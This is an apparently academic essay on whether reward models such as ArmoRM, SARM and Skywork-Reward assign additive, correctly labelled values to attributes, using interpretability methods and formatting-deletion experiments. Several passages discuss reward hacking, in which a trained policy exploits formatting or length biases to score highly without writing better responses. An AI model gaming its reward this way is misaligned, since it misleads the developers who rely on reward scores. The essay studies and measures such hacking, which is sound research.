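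The double difference is zero in both reward columns, so the reward is additive in the two scores for each prompt. But raising safety from 0.4 to 0.9 adds 0.05 to the reward on the algebra prompt and 0.35 on the chemicals prompt. The two middle responses also swap order between the prompts.

No single set of weights fits both prompts. If safety scores vary equally on both kinds of prompt, an auditor who pools the data will estimate a weight of 0.16 for safety when 90% of the prompts are algebra, and 0.40 when half are. This is the garage problem again, with the prompt in place of the neighborhood. The auditor with mostly algebra prompts might conclude that safety hardly affects the reward, even though it has a large effect on the prompts where safety matters.

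Users of ArmoRM can avoid this mistake by reading the weights for each prompt separately. Even then, a large weight doesn't imply a large effect. If two responses differ by 0.01 in safety and 0.5 in helpfulness, a safety weight of 0.7 contributes 0.007 to the gap between their rewards, while a helpfulness weight of 0.1 contributes 0.05.

The preference data may also fail to identify the weights, if two scores such as safety and honesty always rise and fall together.

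### The benchmark result

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which the better response is known. The reward model it was built from scored 83.6, GPT-4 Turbo used as a judge scored 84.2, and a 340-billion-parameter reward model scored 89.3. Compared with the model it was built from, ArmoRM scored 11.7 points higher on difficult chat questions, 10.9 higher on reasoning and 4.4 higher on safety, but 2.5 lower on ordinary chat.

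Wang and colleagues credit the gain to the design of the scores and the gate, but they report no ablation experiments, such as replacing the gate with fixed weights or removing the verbosity correction. New training data may explain part of the gain. For example, the gate's data included 80,000 pairs on step-by-step reasoning, which could have helped in the reasoning category regardless of the design.

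The benchmark also cannot show whether the labels are correct. Swapping the names "honesty" and "safety" in ArmoRM's output would leave every reward, and therefore the benchmark score, unchanged.

### Do the scores measure their labels?

For a fixed prompt, ArmoRM's reward is a sum of nineteen numbers, but these are values for the named attributes only if each number measures the attribute it is named after. A "safety" score that mostly detects refusals, for example, would give a misleading estimate of how much safety adds to the reward.

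*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025; published at AAAI 2026) introduced MRMBench, a benchmark for reward models that covers harmlessness and the five HelpSteer attributes. For each attribute, the researchers freeze the reward model and train a new linear classifier to predict human labels from the model's hidden state. They found that no reward model ranked high on every attribute.

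The next table gives the accuracy on the easier version of the benchmark, in which each attribute has two labels. FsfairX is a reward model based on Llama 3, and ArmoRM was probably built from it. RM-Gemma-2B is a much smaller model.

| Attribute | ArmoRM | FsfairX | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 83.2 | 83.2 | 54.5 |
| Helpfulness | 67.5 | 66.0 | 71.7 |
| Correctness | 69.8 | 69.8 | 74.5 |
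| Coherence | 68.8 | 68.8 | 72.5 |
| Complexity | 90.7 | 90.8 | 90.9 |
| Verbosity | 79.3 | 79.5 | 82.2 |

ArmoRM and FsfairX have almost the same results on MRMBench, and all six figures match exactly on the harder three-label version. This would be expected if they share a frozen network, because the new classifiers take the hidden state as input and don't use ArmoRM's nineteen scores. MRMBench can show that a hidden state contains information about safety, but ArmoRM's safety score may still use the wrong part of it.

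The percentages also need to be compared with a baseline. In the training data for complexity, 87% of responses have the label "basic", so a classifier that always answers "basic" will look accurate. A model with 3 billion parameters matches RM-Gemma-2B exactly on harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, which suggests that both models always predict the more common label. If so, always predicting the more common label is more accurate than using the classifiers trained on ArmoRM's hidden state for all five HelpSteer attributes, and only the harmlessness result is clearly informative.

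Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models, used each to train a policy, and found correlations above 0.8 between benchmark accuracy and the policy's win rate on each attribute. But the ten differed mainly in the amount of preference data they were trained on, and more data could improve performance on all the attributes at once. The correlations therefore don't show that the benchmark measures each attribute separately.

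Huo and colleagues also measured how far each hidden state was from the typical hidden state for each of the six attributes. Some were far from all six, which they take as a sign that the reward may depend on something outside the list. Skipping such responses during training raised the policy's win rate from about 57% to 62.5%, while skipping the same number at random gave 54.3%. But distance is only a rough guide, because a hidden state can be close to the typical one for harmful responses even if the reward ignores harm.

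### Pairs that differ in one attribute

A direct test checks whether a score ranks responses in the same order as people. Ordinary preference pairs are poorly suited to this because the better response is often better in several ways. Suppose a score labelled "helpfulness" really measures length, and the preferred response is longer in 70% of pairs. The score will then rank the preferred response higher 70% of the time. But an accurate verbosity score will do badly if people prefer short answers.

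A score labelled "helpfulness" needs to pass two tests, both using pairs of responses that differ in only one attribute. When the responses are equally long but one is more helpful, the score should be higher for the more helpful one more often than chance, which is impossible for a score that only tracks length. When they are equally helpful but one is longer, the score should hardly change.

An audit of ArmoRM posted to LessWrong, *Do reward models encode what their labels claim* (2026), used this approach. The site's filter rejected the post as AI-assisted writing, and its results are unconfirmed. Some of its labels are also doubtful, since "engagement", "relevance", "depth" and "harmlessness" aren't among the nineteen that Wang and colleagues list.

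The more useful results concern the five attributes that people rated in HelpSteer2, a later dataset that uses HelpSteer's attribute names. The audit's one-attribute pairs are responses whose ratings differ by at least 2 points out of 4 on one attribute and by at most 1 on the others. The table shows how often each score favored the preferred response in ordinary pairs from Anthropic, and how often it favored the response rated higher on that attribute in the one-attribute pairs.

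| Score | Ordinary pairs (%) | One-attribute pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9 | 67.0 |
| Correctness | 44.5 | 64.5 |
| Coherence | 46.9 | 67.1 |
| Complexity | 38.0 | 85.7 |
| Verbosity | 39.0 | 95.0 |

On the ordinary pairs, only one of the nineteen scores passed the audit's threshold of 65%, compared with seventeen on RewardBench. Both results come from the same model, but the datasets measure different things. The verbosity score can agree with verbosity ratings 95% of the time and still favor the rejected response in most ordinary pairs, if people tended to choose shorter answers. The Anthropic data also mix judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harm. When people chose a refusal because it was safer, a correct helpfulness score should often have favored the other response.

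The result for helpfulness is less reassuring, because the helpfulness score doesn't stand out as it should. On the 200 pairs built to differ in helpfulness, it was right 67% of the time, compared with 71% for the scores labelled "safety" and "instruction following". With so few pairs, the 4-point gap could be chance. The pairs also weren't perfectly controlled, because their other ratings could differ by a point.

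The audit also found that many scores overlap. Across 1,600 responses, helpfulness and correctness had a rank correlation of 0.94. Helpful answers are usually correct, so this doesn't prove that either label is wrong. But it makes the weights hard to identify and can mislead researchers who treat the scores as separate goals. For example, *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) evaluates policies on five ArmoRM scores, including three that weren't used in training and represent new preferences. If one of those three nearly duplicates a training score, doing well on it is weak evidence that the policy can handle new preferences.

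Editing a single response gives even tighter control, because the rest of the text stays the same. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* reports that removing the problem statement hardly changes the scores leading reward models give to solutions, while altering numbers or disrupting the reasoning changes them a lot. Ordinary pairs could hide this reliance on consistency, because a correct solution is usually consistent too.

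A full test of ArmoRM would check whether each of its 19 scores changes when any of the other 18 attributes is edited. That takes 19 × 18 = 342 tests. With the usual 5% threshold, about 17 of them would give false alarms even if all the labels were perfect. *Reward Auditor* (2025), which tests reward models under ten kinds of controlled change, uses a statistical correction to limit the share of false alarms.

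### Training on ratings and preferences together

In ArmoRM, the attribute ratings never affect the network that produces the hidden state. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, instead train that network on preference pairs and attribute ratings together. One output learns an overall score from the pairs, while several others learn to predict the ratings. Zhang and colleagues claim that the pairs help make up for the shortage of detailed ratings, which are expensive to collect, and that the ratings make the overall score harder to exploit.

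One experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model with 40,000 preference pairs and the ratings from HelpSteer2. Joint training raised the RewardBench result for the averaged attribute scores from 66.0 to 79.9. An 8-billion-parameter version with a gate like ArmoRM's matched ArmoRM's average of 90.4 over four RewardBench categories, using 20,000 rated examples compared with ArmoRM's roughly 585,000. But with larger datasets, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on difficult chat questions fell from 65.1 to 61.0.

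Zhang and colleagues also tested for reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores without writing better responses. They used each reward model to train policies and, separately, to pick the highest-scoring of up to 405 responses to each prompt. They then scored the responses with a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model, which supplied the gold reward. The gold reward kept rising with the jointly trained model, even when its preference data came from a different source than the test prompts. When the sources differed, the gold reward fell during policy training with a rival method that separates only length from quality.

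A theorem in the paper offers an explanation. Its main assumption is that responses with a higher overall score also tend to have higher total ratings. Under this and other assumptions, the average attribute score is at least c × (overall score) − ε, where c and ε are constants, so a high overall score guarantees a minimum average.

This guarantee only sets a minimum for the average, so a response with a higher overall score can still have a lower average. If c is 0.5 and ε is 0.2, responses with overall scores of 2 and 1 must have averages of at least 0.8 and 0.3, but their actual averages could be 0.8 and 0.9. An average can also hide a serious fault, since four attributes at 0.9 and safety at 0.1 still average 0.74.

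The paper's main experiments measure how well the models rank responses and how well policies trained on them perform, but don't test each attribute score against its label. Joint training could even make the scores match their labels less closely, because a "complexity" score that drifts toward general quality would rank responses better while measuring complexity less accurately. Running the one-attribute pairs through the model with and without joint training would show whether this happens.

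## Inside the reward model: sums over layers and features

ArmoRM's developers built a sum into the model and labelled its terms. An ordinary reward model has no labelled terms, but its last step is usually linear, so its score is already a sum over the network's layers. With some extra training, the score can also become a sum over thousands of learned features. An auditor might hope to use either sum to see how much each attribute adds to the score.

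### The sum over layers

Most reward models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector of numbers for each one. This vector, called the residual stream, starts as a vector looked up for the token. Each layer then adds two vectors to it. One comes from an attention sublayer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other from an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. After the last layer, the reward head computes the score as a weighted sum of the coordinates of the final token's vector.

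Write h for that final vector, w for the head's weights and b for a constant. In a network with 32 layers, numbered from 0 to 31,

r = w · h + b

h = e + a₀ + m₀ + ... + a₃₁ + m₃₁

where e is the starting vector and aᵢ and mᵢ are the outputs of layer i's attention and MLP. Substituting the second line into the first gives

r = w · e + w · a₀ + w · m₀ + ... + w · a₃₁ + w · m₃₁ + b

This step relies only on multiplication distributing over addition. The sum holds for every response and would also hold in a network with random weights, so it is not evidence that the reward is additive in named attributes.

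The rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6 from the first example show why. Suppose b is 1, the attention in layer 5 adds 1 point when a response shows its working, and the MLP in layer 9 adds 2 points when the response is correct. The MLP in layer 30 adds 2 more when both are true. The layer sum gives all four rewards exactly, but showing the working still has no single value, because it adds 1 point to an incorrect response and 3 points to a correct one.

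Transformers also rescale the final vector before the reward head, typically by dividing it by a measure of its size. Suppose one layer adds (3, 0), another adds (0, 4), and the head gives both coordinates a weight of 1. Dividing by the vector's length of 5 gives terms of 0.6 and 0.8 and a reward of 1.4. Without the first layer's output, the vector is (0, 4), its length is 4, and the reward is 1. Removing a term of 0.6 therefore lowers the reward by only 0.4. *reward-lens* treats this rescaling as part of the head's weights. This is harmless for a single response, but it makes the weights differ between responses.

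### Which layers get the credit

Mohammed Suhail Nadaf, who wrote the *reward-lens* library, computed the layer sum for ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward on about 695 pairs from RewardBench. Both models have 8 billion parameters, but Skywork-Reward gives a single score. For each of helpfulness, safety and correctness, the last layer's MLP was among the ten largest terms in at least 192 of 200 pairs in both models. In Skywork-Reward, the MLPs just before it were among the ten largest almost as often.

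Nadaf also applied the reward head to the residual stream after each layer, to see where the gap between the preferred and rejected responses appears. In Skywork, the gap reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, it reached that point earlier, at 64% to 78%, with much more variation between pairs.

These terms don't separate by attribute, at least in Skywork. Nadaf listed the ten components with the most credit for each of four kinds of pair: helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. Any two of Skywork's lists shared 82% to 100% of their combined components. ArmoRM's lists overlapped less, at 43% to 67%. An auditor looking for the part of Skywork that scores safety would therefore find roughly the same late layers that seem to score the other attributes.

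### Replacing a layer's output

Activation patching tests whether the score depends on a component. Nadaf ran each model on a preferred response but replaced one component's output with the output it had produced for the rejected response. If the score drops a lot, it depended on that component.

The next table has the results for one helpfulness pair in Skywork. The second column shows how much more each component added to the preferred response's score than to the other response's, and the fourth shows how far the reward moved when Nadaf patched that component.

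| Largest terms in the sum | Points | Largest patching effects | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, layer 31 | 5.60 | MLP, layer 0 | 30.31 |
| MLP, layer 30 | 1.90 | MLP, layer 1 | 11.53 |
| MLP, layer 29 | 0.91 | Attention, layer 0 | 6.09 |

The late MLPs that dominate the sum had almost no effect when patched. The pattern differed slightly for the correctness pair, where attention in layers 11, 9 and 14 had the largest effects. Patching effects also can't be shares of the reward gap, because patching a single MLP moved the reward by 30 points, while the average gap for Skywork's helpfulness pairs is 6.4.

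Nadaf then ranked all 64 components twice, by the size of their terms and by the size of their patching effects, and measured the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 (p = 0.0002) | −0.282 (p = 0.024) |
| Correctness | −0.255 (p = 0.042) | +0.125 (p = 0.325) |
| Safety | −0.067 (p = 0.598) | +0.075 (p = 0.556) |
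| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Three of the six correlations, all negative, have p-values below 0.05, although the paper's caption counts only two. The p-values treat the 64 components as a sample, but all 64 come from one network processing one pair of responses, so the p-values don't show whether another pair would give the same result. A few extreme components can also change a correlation. For ArmoRM's correctness pair, the correlation is +0.42 when computed from the sizes themselves instead of their ranks.

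### Why the two measures disagree

A term in the layer sum is not an implicit price, because the other terms don't stay fixed when it changes. Each layer's output feeds into the later layers, so changing it changes their outputs too. For example, layer 0 might help identify the words in a response without moving the score directly. Its term would then be close to zero, but corrupting its output would leave every later layer processing the wrong words.

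Redundancy has the opposite effect. Suppose layer 29 adds 5 points, and layer 30 adds whatever is needed to bring the total to 5, which is normally nothing. If a researcher removes layer 29's output, layer 30 supplies the 5 points and the reward doesn't change. The sum therefore attributes 5 points to layer 29, while patching attributes none. Both figures are correct, but neither layer has a fixed value because the two interact.

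Nadaf attributes the disagreement to redundancy and to the network's nonlinear steps, such as attention and rescaling. This can't be the whole explanation, because only the rescaling and the reward head come after the MLP in layer 31. No later layer can compensate for a change in that MLP's output, so replacing the output at the final token should move the reward by roughly 5.60 points.

The likelier explanation is that the two methods use different tokens. The sum uses only the final token, while patching replaces a component's output at every position up to the length of the shorter response. If the preferred response is longer, the patch doesn't reach its final token. Patching the last MLP then has no effect, because that MLP can affect the score only from the final token. Patching the first MLP can still change the score, because attention in later layers carries its output forward. Some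 of the negative correlation may therefore come from the design of the test.

Patching can also exaggerate a component's importance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, warns that a patched value may be incompatible with its new context. This is a concern here because patching puts vectors computed for the words of one answer among the words of another. The same work recommends testing new families of prompts and patching unrelated parts of the network as a control.

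The study is also small, with one pair per attribute for each model. Patching all 64 components takes about 30 minutes a pair, compared with 10 seconds for the sum. For ArmoRM, Nadaf used the average of the nineteen scores' weight vectors, but the real reward weights those scores differently for each prompt, so the ArmoRM results describe a score that ArmoRM doesn't produce. The general warning that a large term in the sum need not have a large effect on the reward still holds, because it follows from how the network works.

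### Adding a concept to the hidden state

Unlike a layer, a direction in the hidden state can be named after a concept. To find such a direction, Nadaf took pairs of responses that differ in a concept, such as agreement with the user, and averaged the differences between their hidden states. Nadaf then moved a response's hidden state up to 2 units either way along this direction and recorded the reward.

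Skywork's reward rose linearly, by 1.002 points per unit of the agreement direction, 0.911 per unit of verbosity and 0.711 per unit of hedging. The paper takes the linear rise for agreement as a strong sign that the model represents agreement as a linear direction.

However, the library adds the direction at the final layer by default, where only the rescaling and the linear reward head remain. Small steps there in almost any direction would change the reward almost linearly, with a slope proportional to the cosine of the angle between the direction and the head's weights. The experiment therefore mostly measures the reward head. The published figures fit this account, since dividing slope by cosine gives between 2.8 and 3.0 for all six concepts.

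The names of the directions are also doubtful. Hedging and confidence should be close to opposites, but adding either direction raises Skywork's reward by a similar amount. Perhaps the example meant to show the concept was also the better or longer answer in most pairs, in which case all six directions partly measure general quality.

A straight line at an earlier layer would be more informative but still wouldn't show that the reward is additive. If the amount of working in the first example could vary smoothly, the reward would rise linearly with it, with a slope of 1 for incorrect responses and 3 for correct ones. A researcher who tested only incorrect responses would see a straight line and miss the interaction.

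If the researcher added the direction early in the network, comparing slopes across responses would reveal the interaction. At the final layer, the slopes would be nearly equal whatever the model had learned, because the head is linear. The interaction would occur in an earlier step, where adding the working to a correct answer moves the hidden state further than adding it to a wrong one.

### SARM: a reward computed from learned features

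A hidden state can be divided in ways other than by layer. *IR³* (2026) points out that when the reward head is linear, any way of writing the hidden state as a sum gives a matching sum for the reward. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognizable idea, so the sum shows how much each idea adds to the reward. Because the autoencoder's output doesn't exactly match the hidden state, this breakdown of the reward is also approximate.

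*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces SARM, a reward model that avoids this error by computing the reward from the features themselves. The paper appeared in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026.

Training has two stages. In the first, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on about a billion tokens of web text. They used hidden states from halfway through a Llama 3 model, taken at the last token of each sentence, in the hope of capturing the meaning of whole passages. For the model with 8 billion parameters, the dictionary has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 can be active at once. In the second stage, they discarded the upper half of the language model and froze the autoencoder. They then trained the lower half, together with one weight per feature, on 80,000 preference pairs. The reward is

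r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + ... + w₆₅₅₃₆z₆₅₅₃₆

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i in the response and wᵢ is its weight.

SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1 used as a judge, 71.8 for a Skywork model and 66.5 for ArmoRM. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the pretrained autoencoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size, SARM's score fell to 68.4. The pretrained features evidently help predict preferences, but this result doesn't show that anyone can name them correctly.

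The formula has no interaction terms because the network handles interactions before computing the features. In a smaller version of SARM, Zhang and colleagues varied the layer that supplies the hidden state. A weighted sum of features scored 36.2 when the features came from layer 7, 53.6 from layer 10 and 62.5 from layer 14, with little further gain from deeper layers. The sum works well only after many nonlinear layers have combined information from the text. A single feature could then represent "correct and shows working", which would hide the interaction between correctness and showing working.

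The limit of 192 active features creates further interactions. If adding a citation activates a new feature, that feature may push the weakest one out of the sum. The citation's effect on the reward then depends on what else is in the response.

### Names given after training

SARM needs no attribute ratings, so its features get their names only after training. Zhang and colleagues collected passages that activate each feature and asked GPT-4o to describe the pattern. Many of the descriptions look sensible. For example, a feature labelled "harmful actions and advice" responds to text about credit card theft and deleting evidence, and it has a negative weight.

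Other labels fit less well. One of the three passages given for "ethical considerations" only invites the user to ask more questions. The same sentence about reusable code appears as an example of both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't guarantee that features will match the concepts people want.

They also tested whether they could use a feature's name to control the reward. They picked the feature most closely associated with safe responses in one dataset and multiplied its weight by a constant. On RewardBench 2, this raised the scores of the preferred responses to safety prompts but hardly changed the distribution of all other scores.

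The formula guarantees part of this result, because changing a feature's weight can only affect responses in which the feature is active. The informative part is that the feature was active mainly in the right responses. But a feature that detects refusals could produce the same result, since refusing is often the safe answer to a dangerous request. A stricter test would use harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses. The comparison group also mixed unsafe answers with everything else, which could hide an unwanted rise in the unsafe answers' scores.

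In *Beyond Routing Weights*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) tested whether SARM's feature descriptions predict when its features are active. They trained SARM on two preference datasets, asked a language model whether each held-out example matched a feature's description, and compared its answers with how strongly the feature was active. The average rank correlation was 0.063 on one dataset and 0.162 on the other, so the descriptions barely predicted when a feature would be active. The researchers' own method scored 0.357 and 0.421. They were testing a rival method, and the SARM figures come from a single training run, but both correlations are low.

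Wang and colleagues also removed individual features, using examples in which the feature was especially active. The model's choice changed in 0.66% and 1.40% of cases. This is a weaker criticism, because even a correctly named feature may rarely decide the outcome when it is one of more than a hundred active features in the sum.

The names may be poor partly because a sparse autoencoder learns its features from general text, separately from the preferences, as the same group notes in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026). A feature can help reconstruct hidden states but have little to do with why people prefer one answer over another. *SparseRM* (2025) addresses this by first identifying the directions relevant to preferences, then building the reward from them.

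Learning the parts of the sum directly from preferences isn't enough either. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* trained models that combine five unnamed scores with weights that depend on the prompt, then checked whether each score specialized in one of four topics, such as cooking or fiction. With ordinary training, only 60.8% of the prompts that relied most on a score came from its main topic. Penalties that encouraged sparse weights and distinct scores raised this to 84.8% but lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 70.2%.

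The architecture and preference data were the same in both cases. Two quite different sets of parts can therefore predict the choices almost equally well, and the penalties the researchers chose determine which set the model learns. This is a failure of identification, like the clothing prices that fit two different sets of weights.

### Factors that can't be negative

Another way to narrow the choice is to forbid negative numbers. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, write the reward as

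r = θ₁Φ₁ + ... + θ₁₀₂₄Φ₁₀₂₄

where θᵢ is the strength of factor i in a response and Φᵢ is its weight, shared by all responses. Neither can be negative. The model treats both as uncertain quantities, with prior distributions that push most of them toward zero. It learns the factors from preference pairs, so they are at least relevant to the reward.

The method reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.488 for an ordinary reward model to 0.123 for the non-negative one, on a set of difficult pairs in which the rejected response is deliberately longer and better formatted. It also raised the average RewardBench score from 64.5 to 72.5. Both models used the same 2-billion-parameter language model and 40,000 training examples.

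Duan and colleagues also claim that the division into factors is mathematically unique, apart from their order and scale. Forbidding negative numbers rules out some alternatives, including any that need the difference between two factors to be negative, but it leaves others. Suppose the reward is 2a + b, where a and b are never negative. It is also a + c, where c = a + b, which is never negative either. Both versions give every response the same reward, so we can't use preference data to choose between them. The priors may settle the choice by favoring the first version, because b is zero more often than c.

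To check whether the factors are stable, the researchers repeated the training with different random starting points, a different language model and a different dataset. They report that seven families of meaning appear in every setting. But their table has four gaps, and for one run it lists factor 823 under both refusing unsafe requests and complying with them.

GPT-5 named the factors by reading the responses in which each was strongest. It called factor 343 a "safety misfire" because the factor responds both to harmful instructions and to pointless refusals, such as a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon. Because strengths and weights can't be negative, this factor can only raise a response's score, and its weight is one of the largest in the model. An auditor who trusted the name would conclude that the model rewards bad answers. But the comparison across runs places the same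 factor in a family described as safety refusals and polite alternative suggestions. An auditor who trusted that description would draw the opposite conclusion about the model's alignment from the same weight.

The interactions between attributes are again hidden inside the terms. Duan and colleagues explain that the deep network computing the factor strengths can capture complex interactions, and only the last step is linear. They present this as an advantage, and it is one for predicting preferences. For an auditor, it means that a factor's weight is the value assigned to whatever the network has combined into that factor.

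### Checking a name by editing the response

A more direct way to check a name is to change the text. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates descriptions of how high-scoring responses differ from low-scoring ones, such as "adding supporting details". It then adds the described behavior to some responses and removes it from others. A description passes if adding the behavior raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward. This tests the words an auditor will read, without assuming which layer or feature carries the behavior.

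Passing shows that the behavior moves the reward in the expected direction in the responses tested, but not that it changes the reward by the same amount in every response. Supporting details could pass every test while adding 3 points to a correct answer and 1 point to a wrong one, so a researcher would still need to check the double difference.

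## Headers, lists and length: the prices a reward model puts on formatting

Formatting is the easiest behavior to check by editing, because a program can remove the symbols that mark headers, bold text and list items without changing a word, whereas it can't isolate honesty or helpfulness this way. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found strong biases toward lists, links, bold text and emojis in human evaluators, GPT-4 and the top reward models on RewardBench. Policies readily exploit these biases because changing a response's format is usually easier than improving the response.

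Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, treated formatting features as goods with prices, much as Rosen treated the attributes of a house. They measured how much a reward model rewards each feature, changed those prices, and checked whether policies trained against the edited model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) responded as the prices implied. This is the closest test so far of the hedonic reading of a reward model.

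### A price measured by deletion

The deletion price of a feature is the average fall in score when a program removes the feature from a response and keeps every other character:

price of k = average of [z(x, y) − z(x, y without k)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and z is the reward, measured in standard deviations. A feature's value covers all its occurrences in a response. A typical response in the study had about 16.5 header and bold elements, so a total value of 0.17 is roughly 0.01 per element.

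*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* adds four style features to a Bradley–Terry model of the votes Arena uses to rank chatbots: length and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. In this regression, each feature gets its own coefficient, as each chatbot does. But the coefficient for headers can pick up the value of an omitted attribute, such as better examples. Using a program to delete the headers from a single answer avoids this problem because the examples stay the same.

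Deleting a response's headers and measuring the change in reward shows how much the headers contribute when all the response's other features are present. It doesn't show how much the same headers would add to plain text.

### Headers and lists together

Wang and colleagues deleted two kinds of formatting, headers with bold text and list markers, from 18,537 responses that had both. The score fell by 0.174 when they deleted only the headers and bold text, by 0.028 when they deleted only the list markers, and by 0.485 when they deleted both. If the reward were additive, the last drop would have been 0.174 + 0.028 = 0.202.

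To apply the double-difference test, set the score of the full response to 0. The response with only headers and bold text then scores −0.028, the one with only list markers scores −0.174, and the one with neither scores −0.485. The double difference is

0 − (−0.028) − (−0.174) + (−0.485) = −0.283,

which is the interaction that Wang and colleagues report. It is negative because each kind of formatting is worth less when the other is present. Economists call such goods substitutes.

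Subtracting scores gives the remaining values. For example, adding headers to plain text raises the score from −0.485 to −0.028, a gain of 0.457. The next table lists these differences, which Wang and colleagues don't report.

| Feature | Added to plain text | Added when the other is present | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold | 0.457 | 0.174 | 0.3155 |
| List markers | 0.311 | 0.028 | 0.1695 |

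The averages split the interaction equally between headers and lists. They add up to 0.485, the full value of the formatting, but so do other splits, such as 0.457 for headers and 0.028 for lists, or 0.174 for headers and 0.311 for lists. Nothing in the reward model favors the equal split, and on these figures neither feature's contribution equals its average, with or without the other feature.

The difference matters to a developer who wants less formatting. List markers seem almost worthless at a value of 0.028, so the developer might remove only the reward for headers. But once the headers are gone, list markers are worth 0.311, about eleven times as much, so training would still encourage the policy to use them.

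The size of the interaction is uncertain because when the program deletes all the formatting, it also joins the lines of each list into one paragraph, which it doesn't do when it deletes only one kind. If joining the lines lowers the score by j points, the interaction is really −0.283 + j, which would be zero if j were 0.283. Wang and colleagues don't report j, so the experiment shows a large departure from additivity in the three deletions but doesn't prove that headers and list markers are its only cause.

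### Two forecasts of what a policy will do

Suppose developers edit a reward model partway through training, and Δr is the resulting change in a response's reward. In the ideal solution described at the start, with penalty strength λ, the edit multiplies the probability of each response by exp(Δr/λ) before rescaling. If Δr is small, this is approximately

new probability = old probability × (1 + (Δr − average Δr)/λ).

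The new average amount of a feature f is the sum of each response's f times its new probability. This average changes by Cov(f, Δr)/λ, where Cov(f, Δr) is the covariance between the feature and the change in reward. A feature becomes more common if the responses that have more of it gain more reward than average from the edit.

Training usually stops well before the ideal solution, but the formula for a single small update has the same form, with the learning rate in place of 1/λ. Wang and colleagues therefore write

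change in f ≈ κ × Cov(f, Δr),

where κ depends on how far training has gone. They compute the covariance among responses to the same prompt and then average over prompts. This covariance forecast needs only a sample of the policy's responses and their scores under the old and new reward models.

The price forecast adds an assumption, that the edit changes only the prices of the listed features:

Δr = Δp₁f₁ + ... + Δpₙfₙ

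Substituting this into the covariance gives

change in fₖ ≈ κ × [Cov(fₖ, f₁)Δp₁ + ... + Cov(fₖ, fₙ)Δpₙ].

Suppose a prompt has four equally likely responses. Edit A adds 1 point to the reward for headers. Edit B does the same and also adds 1 point for any response over 500 tokens.

| Headers | Tokens | Δr, edit A | Δr, edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | 400 | 1 | 1 |
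| Yes | 600 | 1 | 2 |

Under edit A, both forecasts give 0.25κ for headers and 50κ for length. Length rises even though the edit adds no reward for it, because the responses with headers are longer. Under edit B, the covariance forecast increases to 0.375κ for headers and 100κ for length. The price forecast doesn't change, so it misses half the growth in length. It stays the same because, as under edit A, deleting the headers from a response lowers its reward by exactly 1 point more than it did before the edit.

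The two forecasts agree only if the *change* in reward is linear in the listed features, apart from anything unrelated to them. Wang and colleagues say the reward model itself must be additive in the features, but an edit that leaves an existing interaction unchanged doesn't make the forecasts disagree. A gap between the forecasts is therefore evidence about the edit, not about the whole reward model.

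Prices estimated by regression would hide the gap. In edit B, regressing Δr on headers and length gives 1 point for headers and 0.0025 points per token. Putting these prices into the second formula gives 0.375κ and 100κ, exactly the covariance forecast. Least squares guarantees this match for any edit, however badly the prices describe it, so the match adds no new information, as with Brown's second-stage regression. Deletion prices come from separate measurements, so they can disagree with the forecast.

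### Planting prices in a reward model

To test the forecasts, Wang and colleagues needed changes of known size in the values their reward model gave to features. They retrained the model on its original 3,000 preference pairs, plus about 3,000 pairs made by deleting four features (headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of external resources) as well as ordinary sentences.

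The training label for each pair was a probability instead of a simple choice. If the original model scored a response 1 point higher with headers than without them, the corresponding label under Bradley–Terry would be 73%. To raise the value of headers by 4 points, the researchers changed the label to 99.3%, which corresponds to a gap of 5. They also trained a placebo model on the same pairs with unchanged labels, so any difference between the models came from the changed labels and not from the retraining.

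With four features at two price levels each, a full design would need 16 reward models. The researchers used eight, setting the level of the fourth feature according to the other three. As a result, the design can't separate the interaction between headers and lists from the interaction between summaries and resource lists.

Wang and colleagues started from six policies, each with 1.7 billion parameters and already trained for 600 steps. After a 50-step warm-up on the placebo, each policy continued for 200 steps under each of the nine reward models, for 54 runs in all. They had fixed every forecast in advance, using 16 responses to each of 200 prompts.

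The main analysis excludes two of the eight edited models, under a rule set beforehand, because 48% and 30% of their responses reached the length limit. Of the 24 forecasts about the formatting features, 20 had the same sign for all six remaining models, and both methods got all 20 directions right. The methods differed in how well they predicted the sizes of the changes, as the next table shows.

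| Feature | Explained by covariance (%) | Explained by prices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold | 71 | 87 |
| List markers | 91 | 66 |
| Length | 84 | 7 |
| All three | 82 | 50 |

The percentages use one value of κ per feature, fitted to the results, so only the relative sizes are true forecasts. The fitted values were between 41 and 49, far below the 200 that the ideal solution implies. Including the two runaway models widens the gap to 83% versus 15%.

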